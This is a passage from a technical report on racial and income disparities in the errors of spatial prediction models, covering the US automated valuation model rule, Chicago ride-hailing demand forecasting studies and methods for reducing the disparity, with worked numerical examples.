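- test and review a random sample of valuations
- meet the requirements of the relevant nondiscrimination laws

Congress required the first four standards in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal agencies finalize automated valuation model rule* (2024) explains that the agencies added a nondiscrimination standard under a provision allowing other factors they considered appropriate. The relevant laws include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

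The rule applies to a narrower set of uses than the term AVM suggests. The definition in OCC (2024), a document from the regulator of national banks, covers models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value the home securing a loan, so it excludes a county's tax assessments. The rule also exempts appraisers, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Final rule on quality control standards for automated valuation models*.

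The agencies let each bank decide how to structure its controls to meet the standards, so that the controls could match the bank's size and the risk of its transactions (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Lenders can therefore choose between mean and median errors, or between tracts and ZIP codes, and the Veros dispute shows how much such choices can affect the result. The realtors' association had asked for guidance on which AVM practices might violate the Fair Housing Act.

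Opponents have not repealed the rule. Representative Andrew Clyde introduced a resolution in February 2025 to cancel the Federal Reserve's version, but Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracking site, lists no progress since then. A March 2026 executive order directs regulators to consider expanding the use of alternative and AI-based valuations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *What Trump’s Mortgage Credit Executive Order Means For LO's* notes that the order does not change any rules immediately.

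Changes to other rules could affect what the nondiscrimination standard requires. The Federal Housing Finance Agency repealed a separate regulation on fair lending and fair housing, effective 9 March 2026 (*Repeal of Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans*, 2026). In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing its regulations on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. The proposal would leave the courts to decide how the principle applies under the Fair Housing Act (HUD, 2026). Most AVMs do not use race as an input, so a legal challenge to a racial gap in their errors would probably have to rely on disparate impact.

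## Errors in ride-hailing demand forecasts for Chicago

Ride-hailing operators send idle cars to areas where they expect demand, so the main danger is a forecast that is too low. The most detailed evidence on whom these errors affect comes from three studies by overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two use trips in Chicago, and the third feeds forecasts into a simulated dispatch system in Manhattan.

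### The trip records

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips, and it publishes the records. The city's *Transportation Network Providers* dataset for November 2018 to December 2022 rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and leaves out some census tracts to protect riders' privacy. The dataset in the same series that begins in January 2025 follows the same rules, so researchers could repeat the studies on newer trips.

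The privacy rule affects some neighbourhoods much more than others. If two or fewer trips run between the same pair of tracts in the same 15 minutes, the city withholds both tracts and reports only the community area, one of 77 larger districts. About a fifth of weekday trips up to February 2020 lack a tract for this reason. The share is more than half across the south and west of the city, where incomes tend to be lower.

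Zheng and colleagues need a more precise location than a community area to place a trip on their one-kilometre grid, but they do not say in their description of the data how they treated trips without a census tract. If they dropped these trips, the demand they recorded in many Black neighbourhoods is less than half the true number of trips, and the undercount would not show up in the residuals. Zhuang and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting demand for the 77 community areas.

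### Better on average, worse in Black communities

Zheng and colleagues counted trips that began between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. and tested their forecasts on the period from 22 August to 23 December 2019. They compared several methods on the same 175 squares, 73 of which are majority-Black. The figures are mean absolute errors (MAE) in rides per hour:

| Method | All squares | Black communities | Other communities |
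|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 8.00 | 1.55 | 12.61 |
| Moving average | 7.93 | 1.41 | 12.60 |
| ARIMA | 7.16 | 1.36 | 11.31 |
| LSTM | 8.81 | 2.08 | 13.62 |
| Conv-LSTM | 6.36 | 1.81 | 9.61 |
| SA-Net | 6.28 | 1.69 | 9.56 |

ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts each square from its own past counts. LSTM is a neural network that carries information forward from one hour to the next. Conv-LSTM adds convolution, so it also uses data from the surrounding squares. The researchers designed SA-Net themselves.

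Replacing ARIMA with Conv-LSTM cuts the overall error by 11% but raises it by 33% in Black communities. A developer who checked only the overall error would miss this increase. The error rises by an average of 0.45 rides per square in the 73 squares in Black communities, a total of 33 rides, but this is outweighed by an average fall of 1.70 rides per square in the other 102, a total of 173.

The main cause of the error in Black communities is more likely to be the training target than smoothing across neighbouring squares, because adding the neighbours to the LSTM network reduces that error from 2.08 to 1.81. The training target consists largely of squared errors, so cutting an error from ten rides to nine reduces the total by 19, while cutting one from two rides to one reduces it by three. When a network learns one set of weights for the whole city, improving its forecasts for busy squares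 therefore reduces the total most. ARIMA fits each square separately, so busy squares do not affect its forecasts for quiet ones.

Even with Conv-LSTM, the absolute error is about five times as large outside Black communities as within them, because the squares outside include downtown, where most trips begin. Errors in Black communities may still be larger relative to demand, so their lower absolute error does not mean that their forecasts are better.

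### The gap in percentage error

Zheng and colleagues compare groups by mean percentage error (MPE), which keeps the sign of each error and measures it relative to local demand. Their MPE gap is the MPE in Black communities minus the MPE elsewhere. They connect this gap to equality of odds, a fairness criterion that here means everyone who wants a ride should have the same chance of being counted in the forecast, wherever they live.

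Conv-LSTM had a mean percentage error of +35.0% in Black communities and −1.1% elsewhere, a gap of 36.1 percentage points. It under-predicted in Black communities at every time of day. The gap between low-income and other communities was 19.3 points.

The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because percentage errors behave oddly where demand is low. The calculation leaves out every hour with no rides. In a square that averages one ride every two hours, the remaining hours all have at least one ride, so even a perfect forecast of 0.5 looks too low in each of them. In slightly busier squares, large percentage over-predictions outweigh this effect and pull the MPE down. If riders act independently and the forecast is exactly the expected number of rides, the MPE would be:

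| Expected rides per hour | MPE of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% |
| 1 | +23% |
| 2 | −15% |
| 5 | −29% |
| 20 | −6% |
| 100 | −1% |

If most Black communities in the study average one ride an hour or fewer, much of the 35% shortfall could come from the measure itself. If they average between two and five, the real shortfall is larger than 35%. The researchers could settle this by dividing total predicted rides by total observed rides in each group, including hours with no rides.

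Comparisons between models are safer, since every model is tested on the same squares and hours. If one model has a lower MPE in Black communities than another, its forecasts there are higher.

Some of the under-prediction probably comes from the formula the model is trained to minimise. Zheng and colleagues add squared percentage errors, with a weight of ten, to the squared errors, and they note that minimising percentage error tends to push forecasts down in low-demand areas. Suppose a square is equally likely to have one ride or three in an hour. The average is two, but the forecast that minimises their published formula is about 1.3, because the formula penalises an error of one ride much more when the true count is one than when it is three. In a square equally likely to have 190 or 210 rides, the best forecast is almost exactly 200. The formula does not refer to race, but it lowers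 forecasts where demand is low, as it is in most Black communities.

### SA-Net and its penalty

Zheng and colleagues try two remedies, a new kind of convolution and an extra term in the training target.

An ordinary convolution gives a neighbouring square the same weight everywhere in the city. SA-Net, short for socially aware network, reduces the weight when the two squares have different populations. It first combines 13 census variables, including population density, racial makeup, income and car ownership, into a single score, f, for each square. The network learns how much each variable counts. It then multiplies the usual weight between squares i and j by

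exp(−½(fᵢ − fⱼ)²)

The multiplier is 1 if the scores are equal, 0.61 if they differ by one and 0.14 if they differ by two. A wealthy square therefore has less influence on a low-income square next to it.

Compared with Conv-LSTM, SA-Net cut the MAE by 0.12 rides in Black communities and 0.05 elsewhere, although its errors outside Black communities were slightly larger in the evening peak. The MPE gap fell from 36.1 to 27.2 points. Giving Conv-LSTM the same census variables as extra inputs made it slightly less accurate, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. SA-Net's error in Black communities, 1.69 rides, was still 24% higher than ARIMA's and higher than that of a historical average.

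The extra term penalises any association between percentage error and race:

L = L_accuracy + γ × |Σ z̃ᵢ × (y − ŷ)/y|

Here z̃ᵢ is the Black share of residents in square i, standardised so that its mean across squares is zero. The sum covers every square and hour with at least one ride, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If two squares have standardised shares of +1 and −1, and percentage errors of +30% and zero respectively, the penalty is 0.3γ. If both errors are +30%, the penalty is zero although the model is now worse, so the accuracy term has to prevent that outcome.

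The sum, which the researchers call a covariance, is only approximately one, because the standardised shares average zero over all squares but not over the hours left after empty hours are removed. Quiet squares with a high share of Black residents lose more hours, so a uniform percentage error would still produce a small penalty.

These are the results when the penalty targets race:

| Model | γ | MAE | MPE, Black communities | MPE, other communities | MPE gap (points) |
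|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM | 0 | 6.358 | +35.0% | −1.1% | 36.1 |
| Conv-LSTM | 5 | 6.356 | +20.5% | −1.3% | 21.8 |
| Conv-LSTM | 10 | 6.370 | +5.2% | −3.2% | 8.4 |
| SA-Net | 0 | 6.279 | +23.5% | −3.7% | 27.2 |
| SA-Net | 5 | 6.259 | +21.2% | −2.4% | 23.5 |
| SA-Net | 10 | 6.228 | +12.4% | +1.2% | 11.1 |

The penalty cuts Conv-LSTM's gap by 77%, while switching to the new architecture, SA-Net, without a penalty cuts it by 25%. With the strongest penalty, Conv-LSTM has a smaller gap than SA-Net. Conv-LSTM's reduction comes entirely from higher forecasts in Black communities. These also account for about 70% of SA-Net's reduction, and lower forecasts elsewhere account for the rest.

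The penalty hardly changes the overall MAE, but at the strongest setting Conv-LSTM's mean absolute percentage error rose from 42.7% to 44.8%. Zheng and colleagues do not report the MAE by race after adding the penalty, so their results do not show whether forecasts in Black communities became more accurate or only higher. Opposite errors at different times of day cancel out in the penalty. At the strongest setting, Conv-LSTM's MPE in Black communities was about zero in the morning peak and negative after 6 p.m., so by this measure it had begun to over-predict evening demand.

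A penalty on income had less consistent effects. It cut Conv-LSTM's racial gap to 0.2 points, lower than the penalty on race did, but left SA-Net's at 20.7 points. Black and low-income communities overlap heavily on Chicago's South Side, so a penalty on income can be expected to narrow the racial gap somewhat. The difference between the two networks and the small improvements in MAE may be partly luck, because each figure is an average of only three training runs, with no range reported.

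The race penalty also reduced the spatial clustering of SA-Net's percentage errors, lowering their Moran's I from 0.477 to 0.284. The penalty contains no spatial weights, but one would expect this effect in a segregated city, where race and location are correlated.

### Changing which areas the model treats as neighbours

SA-Net needs census data, and its penalty needs the racial makeup of every square. Zhuang and colleagues point out that privacy rules or regulations can prevent developers from using this information. They ask whether a model can reduce racial disparity without such data by making its residuals less clustered.

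The study used ride-hailing trips from 1 September to 30 December 2019, counted in 15-minute intervals. It tested four published graph networks (DCRNN, DSTAGNN, STGCN and AGCRN), which differ mainly in how they combine information across areas and over time. The standard version of STGCN over-predicted demand in central Chicago and under-predicted it in the south, where more residents belong to racial minorities.

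A graph network relies on an adjacency matrix, A, which sets how much each area borrows from every other area. The researchers' residual-aware attention block adjusts this matrix during training:

1. The network makes its forecasts and calculates the residual for each area.
2. Learned transformations turn the residuals into two sets of numbers, Q (queries) and K (keys), each between −1 and 1.
3. The block multiplies them to get a score for every pair of areas, S = QKᵀ/√|K|.
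4. A softmax function turns each area's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These form the matrix H.
5. The block multiplies each number in A by the matching number in H. The network uses the result in the next round of training.

If the network has learned to give two areas a low score, it shares less information between them in the next round. The steps do not specify which areas should get low scores. In the researchers' examples, the block linked Lake View to another under-predicted area, and O'Hare, which the model over-predicted, to an under-predicted one. For North Lawndale, the highest weights went to distant areas. But because the block multiplies the original matrix, a pair of distant areas whose original value is near zero still has a value near zero, however much attention the block assigns to it.

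The weights in each row of H add up to 1 across 77 areas, so they average about 0.013. Unless the network rescales the matrix afterwards, as many graph networks do, the block would weaken nearly all borrowing of information between areas. Some of the block's effect could then come from a general reduction in smoothing rather than from the residuals. A test with equal weights for every pair of areas would separate the two explanations.

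#### The training target

Zhuang and colleagues also change what the network minimises:

L = mean squared error + λₛDₛ + λ_dD_d

Both λ values are 0.05 by default. To calculate Dₛ, the network separates under-predictions from over-predictions, uses the adjacency matrix to add up each kind around every area, and measures how much these totals vary across the city. A large value means that some areas have much more under-prediction or over-prediction around them than others. D_d is either Moran's I plus 1, to keep it from being negative, or an entropy index, which measures how unevenly the residuals are distributed. Neither term uses demographic data.

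To check the effect on race, the researchers created the Scaled Disparity Index (SDI). It combines two correlations: c₁ between the residuals and the minority share of residents, and c₂ between the residuals and the majority share:

SDI = |c₁ − c₂| / (|c₁| + |c₂|) × √|c₁c₂|

They added the parts to STGCN one at a time:

| Version of STGCN | MAE | SDI | Moran's I | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
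| Original | 6.948 | 0.337 | 0.394 | 1.506 |
| Attention block | 7.830 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.402 |
| Block and Dₛ | 7.257 | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.854 |
| Block and Moran's I penalty | 10.465 | 0.151 | 0.251 | 0.842 |
| Block and entropy penalty | 8.028 | 0.044 | −0.136 | 0.525 |

The block alone cut the SDI by 54% and removed the measured clustering, but it raised the MAE by 13%. Compared with the block alone, adding a penalty on Moran's I raised Moran's I from zero to 0.251 and the MAE by 34%. The penalty may have been too small to prevent clustering. If the network measures errors in rides, the mean squared error is at least 48 (the square of the MAE), while the penalty can hardly exceed 0.1, so it would have almost no influence on training.

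Chance is another possible reason. The paper reports results for the version with the block and Dₛ twice, once with an SDI of 0.140 and a Moran's I of 0.212, and once with an SDI of 0.235 and a Moran's I of 0.010. If these are two training runs of the same design, the variation between runs is as large as many of the effects. The evidence that the SDI falls is stronger, since it fell in all 12 combinations of network and training target in the main experiment. The best result came from AGCRN, where the SDI dropped from 0.316 to 0.007 and the MAE rose by less than 1%.

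AGCRN also shows that weakly clustered errors can still follow race. Its original Moran's I was only 0.064, compared with 0.394 for STGCN, but the two networks had almost the same SDI. A developer who used Moran's I to decide whether to correct AGCRN would probably have left it uncorrected.

#### Problems with the measures

Because the SDI multiplies its two correlations, it is zero whenever either of them is zero. For example, if the model under-predicts in Black areas and over-predicts in Latino ones, the residuals could have a correlation of 0.8 with the Black share and none with the white share, and the index would be zero despite the disparity. If the minority share instead includes everyone who is not white, the two correlations are equal and opposite, and the index is the absolute value of either one. The index also drops the sign, so it cannot show which group's areas the model under-predicts.

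The entropy index requires non-negative numbers, so the researchers add a constant, m, to every residual. With their settings, the index equals

Var(r) / (2(r̄ + m)²)

where r̄ is the average residual. The value of m is arbitrary as long as it is large enough. For residuals of −10, 0, 0 and 10, the index is 0.25 if m is 10 and 0.0625 if m is 20, although the errors are the same.

Choosing the smallest possible m each time would not solve the problem. If the −10 becomes −30, the smallest m rises from 10 to 30 and the index falls from 0.25 to 0.18, so a worse over-prediction makes the model look fairer. If m stays fixed, a network can improve its score by under-predicting everywhere. With m at 10, lowering all four forecasts by ten rides cuts the index from 0.25 to 0.0625. This may help explain why STGCN's MAE rose by 34% and its entropy index fell by 76% in the version that combined the block,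 Dₛ and the entropy penalty.

Zhuang and colleagues also count any decrease in Moran's I as an improvement, even below zero, so DCRNN's change from 0.182 to −0.135 counts as a 174% reduction. A negative value indicates a chessboard pattern of errors. This may be better for riders than one large under-served district, since a spare car could be in the next area, but the errors are no smaller.

This affects the headline result in the abstract, where Zhuang and colleagues report a 48% improvement in fairness for a 9% increase in error. The 48% is the average change in the entropy index (18%), the SDI (47%) and Moran's I (80%). If only movement towards zero counts as progress for Moran's I, its average improvement is 54% and the headline figure falls to about 40%. Either way, an average of three such different quantities has no clear meaning for riders. The mean residuals in mostly Black areas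 and in mostly white areas, before and after the correction, would be easier to interpret.

The introduction also describes crime and accident reports as part of the case study, but all the published results are for travel demand. These results are not evidence that the method would work for crime, where police patrols and victims' decisions shape the records.

### From forecasts to waiting times

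Demand forecasts affect riders only through how operators use them. In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated this use for 63 taxi zones in Manhattan. They trained forecasting models on trips from February to June 2019 and used the forecasts to direct 2,000 simulated cars in response to demand on 26 June. The simulator matched riders with cars every 30 seconds and moved idle cars towards expected demand every five minutes.

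Their forecasting model starts from STGCN. It strengthens the links between zones that are close together and have similar poverty rates and minority shares. The researchers then add up to two penalties. One discourages percentage errors that vary between zones, and the other discourages over-prediction:

γ × Σ max(0, ŷ − y)

This penalty pushes forecasts down, while Zheng and colleagues' correction raised them in Black communities. Guo and colleagues argue that over-prediction is the worse error when forecasts are uncertain, because it sends cars on wasted journeys. The two positions are compatible, because if every forecast is 10% too low, each zone still has the right share of expected demand. Riders in one neighbourhood lose out when its forecast is a smaller fraction of actual demand than the forecasts for other neighbourhoods.

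The dispatch system also has fairness weights between 0.9 and 1. Leaving a rider unserved counts for slightly more in outlying zones with more poverty and larger minority populations. With these weights in place, the results were:

| Forecast | MAE (rides per zone in five minutes) | Average wait (seconds) | Standard deviation of waits across zones (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 0 | 89.65 | 22.07 |
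| Historical average | 3.699 | 90.55 | 22.76 |
| STGCN | 3.130 | 89.83 | 22.52 |
| New model, weak penalty on uneven errors | 3.136 | 89.39 | 21.06 |
| New model, strong penalty on uneven errors | 3.548 | 90.44 | 20.62 |

Both versions of the new model in the table also include the penalty on over-prediction. The researchers highlight the version with the weak penalty on uneven errors. Compared with STGCN, it reduced the standard deviation of waits by 6.5% (1.5 seconds) and the average wait by 0.5% (less than half a second).

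Forecast errors had very little effect on waiting times in this simulation. The average wait was only 0.18 seconds shorter with perfect knowledge of demand than with STGCN, and two of the imperfect forecasts produced more even waits than perfect knowledge did. Guo and colleagues attribute such results to approximations in the dispatch system. Manhattan is small and dense, and the simulated fleet left fewer than 2% of riders unserved, so there was usually a car nearby. The same percentage error could matter much more on Chicago's South Side, where trips are sparse, but the simulation did not test this. Because only one day was simulated, differences of a few tenths of a second could also be due to chance.

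The simulation does not measure racial or income disparity in service either. Guo and colleagues do not report waits by race or income, and the standard deviation across zones can fall either because waits get shorter in poor zones or because they get longer in well-served ones.

Both Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that extends beyond a single day, in which poor service discourages people from requesting rides, which lowers recorded demand and then future forecasts. The Manhattan study could not reproduce this effect because its simulated riders' demand was fixed in advance.

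### Bikeshare and evidence from other cities

Research on fairness in demand forecasting began with shared bikes. In 2020, Yan and Howe published FairST, a neural network with a fairness penalty, and in 2021 they published EquiTensors, a method designed to remove demographic information from the data before forecasting. Researchers still use their region-based fairness gap, which is the predicted demand per resident in advantaged areas minus the same figure for disadvantaged areas.

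That is a gap in predictions, not in errors. It treats equal predicted use per person as the goal, so a perfect forecast fails the test wherever actual use differs. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *FairDRL-ST*, make this visible by listing the gap in the observed data beside the gap in each forecast for New York taxis:

| Taxi data or forecast | MAE | Gap in demand per person | Distance from the observed gap |
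|---|---|---|---|
| Observed demand | – | 114.76 | 0 |
| FairST without its penalty | 4.54 | 88.17 | 26.59 |
| FairST with a penalty on individual gaps | 4.85 | 10.63 | 104.13 |
| FairDRL-ST | 4.47 | 24.45 | 90.31 |

The last column shows the gap in residuals per person. The penalty makes FairST much fairer by Yan and Howe's measure, but it makes this gap about four times as large, because the model now predicts too few rides in advantaged areas relative to disadvantaged ones.

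This can be a sensible choice if the records understate how much people in disadvantaged areas would use the service if it were better. The output is then a plan for allocating vehicles, and a developer should not present it as a forecast of next hour's trips. Zheng and colleagues' gap in percentage error avoids this problem because perfect forecasts would give a gap of zero.

The same question arises when a bikeshare system expands. In *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, Zhao and Luo (2026) forecast demand in New York and Seattle at new stations, which have no demand history. When they ranked New York's candidate stations by predicted demand alone, only 20% of the top ten were in areas below the city's median income, compared with 52% of all candidates. Their fairness penalty reduces the difference in predicted demand per person, so it has the same limitation as FairST's. They report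 that removing the penalty widens this difference from 1.14 to 1.93 in one passage but by 0.47 in another, and they also contradict themselves on whether the penalty makes forecasts more or less accurate.

One of their tables does compare errors by income, for 16 new stations in the New York system. The MAE, apparently in standardised units, was:

| Income of the surrounding tract | Stations | MAE |
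|---|---|---|
| $90,000 to $149,000 | 6 | 0.343 |
| $60,000 to $85,000 | 3 | 0.588 |
| $36,000 to $59,000 | 2 | 0.717 |
| Not available | 5 | 1.586 |

Error rises as income falls, but the lowest income band has only two stations. Zhao and Luo put the five stations without income data in the low-income group, and those five account for most of that group's error. The table also does not show whether the model under-predicted at those stations.

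*FairTP* (2024) groups regions by sensor coverage rather than race. It finds that road traffic forecasts are worse in regions with fewer sensors, and its method improves them without much loss elsewhere. The Texas audit by Kumar and colleagues compares racial groups, but it examines predictions of where individuals go next, not of how many rides an area needs. None of these studies measures signed demand errors by race, so they neither confirm nor contradict the under-prediction that Zheng and colleagues found in Black communities in Chicago.

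## Ways to reduce the disparity and what each one costs

Some corrections make predictions more accurate where they are worst, and others only move error from one group of neighbourhoods to another. The two-slope example shows the difference. In that example, 80% of areas had two rides per job, the other 20% had one, and the model used a single slope, b, for all of them.

If the modeller gives both groups equal weight in training, the model minimises

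0.5(2 − b)² + 0.5(1 − b)²

The minimum is at b = 1.5. For areas with 100 jobs, the results are:

| | Every area counts equally (b = 1.8) | Both groups count equally (b = 1.5) | A separate slope for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual in the larger group | +20 | +50 | 0 |
| Residual in the smaller group | −80 | −50 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0 |

Weighting the groups equally makes their errors the same size but raises the average squared error by 56%, from 0.16x² to 0.25x², because the larger group's total squared error rises by more than the smaller group's falls. Adding a feature that separates the groups removes both errors.

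Equal weighting also leaves the gap in mean residual at 100 rides, because with any single slope b the gap is (2 − b)x − (1 − b)x = x. An auditor would conclude that the disparity had gone if they compared mean absolute errors, but would see no change if they compared mean residuals. The reweighted model under-predicts by an average of 30 rides per area across the city, whereas the original model's average residual was zero.

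### Collecting data where it helps most

More records reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from small samples. If sale prices within a neighbourhood have a standard deviation of σ and the model estimates the price level from n sales, the expected squared error is σ²/n. One more sale reduces it by σ²/(n(n + 1)), which is about 500 times as much in a neighbourhood with four sales as in one with 100.

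The developer should collect data where each extra record is likely to reduce error most for its cost, which may not be where error is highest. Suppose one neighbourhood has a squared error of 900, of which 850 is noise, and another has 600, of which 100 is noise. If the rest is variance, unlimited data would cut the error by 50 in the first and by 500 in the second. Plotting each neighbourhood's error against the number of training records gives a rough estimate of how much more data could reduce it.

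Targeted collection also changes the mix of records. If the modeller in the two-slope example added areas from the smaller group until they made up half the training data, the slope would move to 1.5, as it does with equal weights. Without a better feature or a more flexible model, the new data would redistribute the error between the groups.

In the 2026 version of their position paper, Saxena and colleagues recommend collecting fresh data from under-sampled areas to break feedback loops, even when a model does not rank those areas highly. In the short term, inspectors would find fewer problems. Suppose they find a problem on 40% of visits to areas the model ranks highly and on 15% of visits to randomly chosen areas. A city that makes ten of every 100 visits at random would find two or three fewer problems per 100 visits, but it would gain records that do not depend on its past forecasts.

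Some data are hard to collect at any price. A city can pay for more inspections or appraisals, but it cannot increase the number of home sales. Collecting more crime data may require more police patrols, which could do more harm than the original prediction error.

### Adding local features

New features can reduce noise, as census variables did in the property tax study. But an imperfect feature can make predictions worse for some areas.

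Suppose the modeller in the two-slope example finds a marker that correctly classifies 90% of the areas in each group. Least squares then predicts 197 rides per 100 jobs for areas marked as belonging to the larger group and 131 for areas marked as belonging to the smaller one.

| Average squared error | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 400 | 486 |
| Smaller group | 6,400 | 1,799 |
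| All areas | 1,600 | 748 |

The overall error falls by more than half. The larger group's error rises slightly because a tenth of its areas have a true value of 200 but now get a forecast of 131.

A modeller who does not know which feature is missing can give each neighbourhood its own adjustment, as the Boston house-price model did. With few records, the adjustment is unreliable, so many statistical models use only part of it:

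adjustment = n / (n + σ²/τ²) × average residual in the neighbourhood

Here σ is the standard deviation of residuals within neighbourhoods and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between them. The method leaves the most bias where records are scarce. If σ is $80,000 and τ is $40,000, the model applies 96% of the average residual in a neighbourhood with 100 sales but only half in one with four. If the original model under-predicts by $30,000 in both, the expected shortfall after the adjustment is about $1,200 in the first and $15,000 in the second.

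### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Reweighting minimises Σ w_g L_g, where L_g is the average error in group g and w_g is its weight. Worst-group training instead minimises the largest L_g. One common algorithm adjusts the weights as it goes:

1. Give each group a starting weight.
2. Train the model briefly on the weighted error.
3. Measure each group's error and multiply its weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small positive number.
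4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

In the two-slope example, the weights settle at one half each and the slope at 1.5. Both methods address the bias of a model that is too rigid to fit every group. If the model can fit all the groups well, changing the weights makes little difference.

Weighting records unequally also increases variance. With 800 records from the larger group and 200 from the smaller one, giving each group the same total weight reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640.

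Worst-group training can also raise one group's error to offset unpredictable noise in another group's outcomes. Suppose the smaller group's outcomes include noise with a variance of 2,000, which no model can predict. At 100 jobs, the slope that minimises the larger of the two groups' errors is 1.4, and both groups have an average squared error of 3,600. Without the noise, the slope would be 1.5 and both errors would be 2,500. Subtracting each group's noise variance before comparing the errors would return the slope to 1.5, but analysts often cannot measure noise separately from bias.

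Both methods require a group label for each training record. The finished model makes predictions without group labels, which can matter if the groups are racial.

### Correcting predictions afterwards

The simplest correction adds each group's average residual to its predictions. This can miss errors that cancel out. If a model over-predicts by ten when its forecasts are low and under-predicts by ten when they are high, the group's average residual can be zero.

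Multicalibration checks for such errors. It requires the average residual to be close to zero within every group at every level of prediction:

|average of (y − ŷ) among records in group g with a prediction near v| ≤ α

The groups can overlap, so one home might belong to both the majority-Black and the low-income groups. A basic algorithm works on records that the modeller did not use for training:

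1. Sort the predictions into bands, such as 0–10 rides and 10–20 rides.
2. Calculate the average residual for every combination of group and band that has enough records.
3. If any average is more than α from zero, add it to all the predictions in that combination.
4. Recalculate the bands and repeat until every average is within α of zero.

Each correction lowers the squared error within the combination by the square of its average residual, so overall accuracy on these records improves. This also guarantees that the algorithm stops. If α is five rides and each combination has at least 1% of the records, every correction cuts the overall squared error by at least 0.25. A model with an initial squared error of 100 therefore needs at most 400 corrections.

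In the two-slope example, multicalibration would change the forecast for 100 jobs from 180 in both groups to 200 in the larger group and 100 in the smaller one. It can do this only by using each area's group membership, which the original model lacked, so the developer needs that information for every new prediction.

Multicalibration removes systematic errors but not noise, so some groups can still have larger errors than others. It also leaves compression within groups, because it sorts homes by predicted value, not true value. It also needs a lot of data. With 20 separate groups and ten bands of predicted value, 5,000 records leave an average of 25 per combination. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 40 rides, the mean of 25 residuals has a standard error of about eight rides, so a small correction may be fitting chance variation.

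A city that buys a model may not have the data used to train it. *PROMIS* (2025) describes a correction for such cases. The method minimises a measure of spatial bias designed to resist gerrymandering, while limiting how far performance can move from the original model's. The paper reports less spatial bias with minimal loss of performance.

Another approach is to redraw district boundaries to reduce calibration error across districts. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) starts with predictions on a fine grid, divides the map into new districts, replaces each person's location with their new district and runs the classification again. But merging areas into larger districts can lower this error even if no prediction changes, because opposite errors cancel out. An auditor should therefore also check the result on fixed boundaries.

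### Training across many maps

Reweighting by neighbourhood has the same weakness, because the result depends on where the boundaries are. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, addressed this by training a model on many different grids. Their objective is the average, over all the grids, of

(1/m) Σ |Mᵢ − E|

where m is the number of cells in a grid, Mᵢ is the model's accuracy score in cell i, and E is the average score of an ordinary model across the cells. The training has two levels. A "referee" measures accuracy in each cell, then the network trains on its usual prediction error with the priorities that the referee has set:

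1. Train an ordinary network and calculate E.
2. Choose a grid at random, such as two rows by three columns.
3. Calculate each cell's shortfall, max(E − Mᵢ, 0).
4. Give the cell with the largest shortfall the full learning rate, which controls how strongly its records change the network. Give cells with no shortfall a rate of zero, and scale the rest in between.
5. Train the network, then choose another grid.

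Suppose four cells score 0.40, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.78, so their average, E, is 0.55. The first cell gets the full learning rate, the second gets a sixth of it, and the other two get zero. The third cell gets zero despite being below average because the formula subtracts the smallest shortfall, which is its own, from every shortfall.

The separate referee lets the researchers use an exact accuracy score that a network cannot train on directly. They also don't have to choose how strong to make a fairness penalty.

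They tested the method on satellite maps of crops in California's Central Valley, using 24 grids of up to five rows and five columns. Accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed crops against false detections. The weighted version gives common crops more influence, and the unweighted version treats all crops equally. The distances are averages over the 24 grids:

| Training method | Weighted F1 | Cells' distance from the mean | Unweighted F1 | Cells' distance from the mean |
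|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.572 | 0.057 | 0.377 | 0.038 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.566 | 0.055 | 0.381 | 0.033 |
| Two-level method | 0.573 | 0.046 | 0.374 | 0.023 |
| Two-level method without an ordinary network first | 0.507 | 0.066 | 0.318 | 0.020 |

The two-level method reduced the differences between cells by 21% on the weighted score and 39% on the unweighted one, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Training on a single grid of four strips helped on that grid but much less on others.

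The same paper's results suggest an option that requires fewer resources. The researchers trained one network twice and got almost the same overall score for tomatoes, 0.573 and 0.572, but different patterns of accuracy across the map. A developer could train several models, choose the one with the smallest gap among those that are equally accurate, and confirm the choice on new data.

This flexibility can also be abused. *B-Fair* cites related work which found that developers can steer a model towards a wide range of fairness results on different maps without losing accuracy. A company could therefore make a model look fair on the boundaries an auditor is likely to use.

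#### Later tests in new areas

The 2022 method assumes that the developer trains and uses the model in the same region. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness*, tested it on areas outside the training data, using crop maps and traffic accidents in Iowa. Each model received a small sample of local records before the test. The table averages three sets of 30 tests each:

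| Method | Crop F1 (higher is better) | Spread across locations | Accident error (lower is better) | Spread across locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.679 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.113 |
| Two-level method from 2022 | 0.645 | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.117 |
| Meta-learning without a fairness goal | 0.717 | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.093 |
| Meta-Ref, the new method | 0.711 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.089 |

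The 2022 method did not transfer well. It was less accurate than an ordinary network on both tasks and barely reduced the spread for crops. Meta-Ref did better. It trains on many small groups of locations so that its referee learns to set learning rates in new places.

Much of Meta-Ref's advantage over the ordinary network came from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Meta-learning without a fairness goal produced about half of the reduction in spread for crops and more than four-fifths of it for accidents. Making a model better at learning from a few local records may therefore reduce disparities more than adding a fairness goal does.

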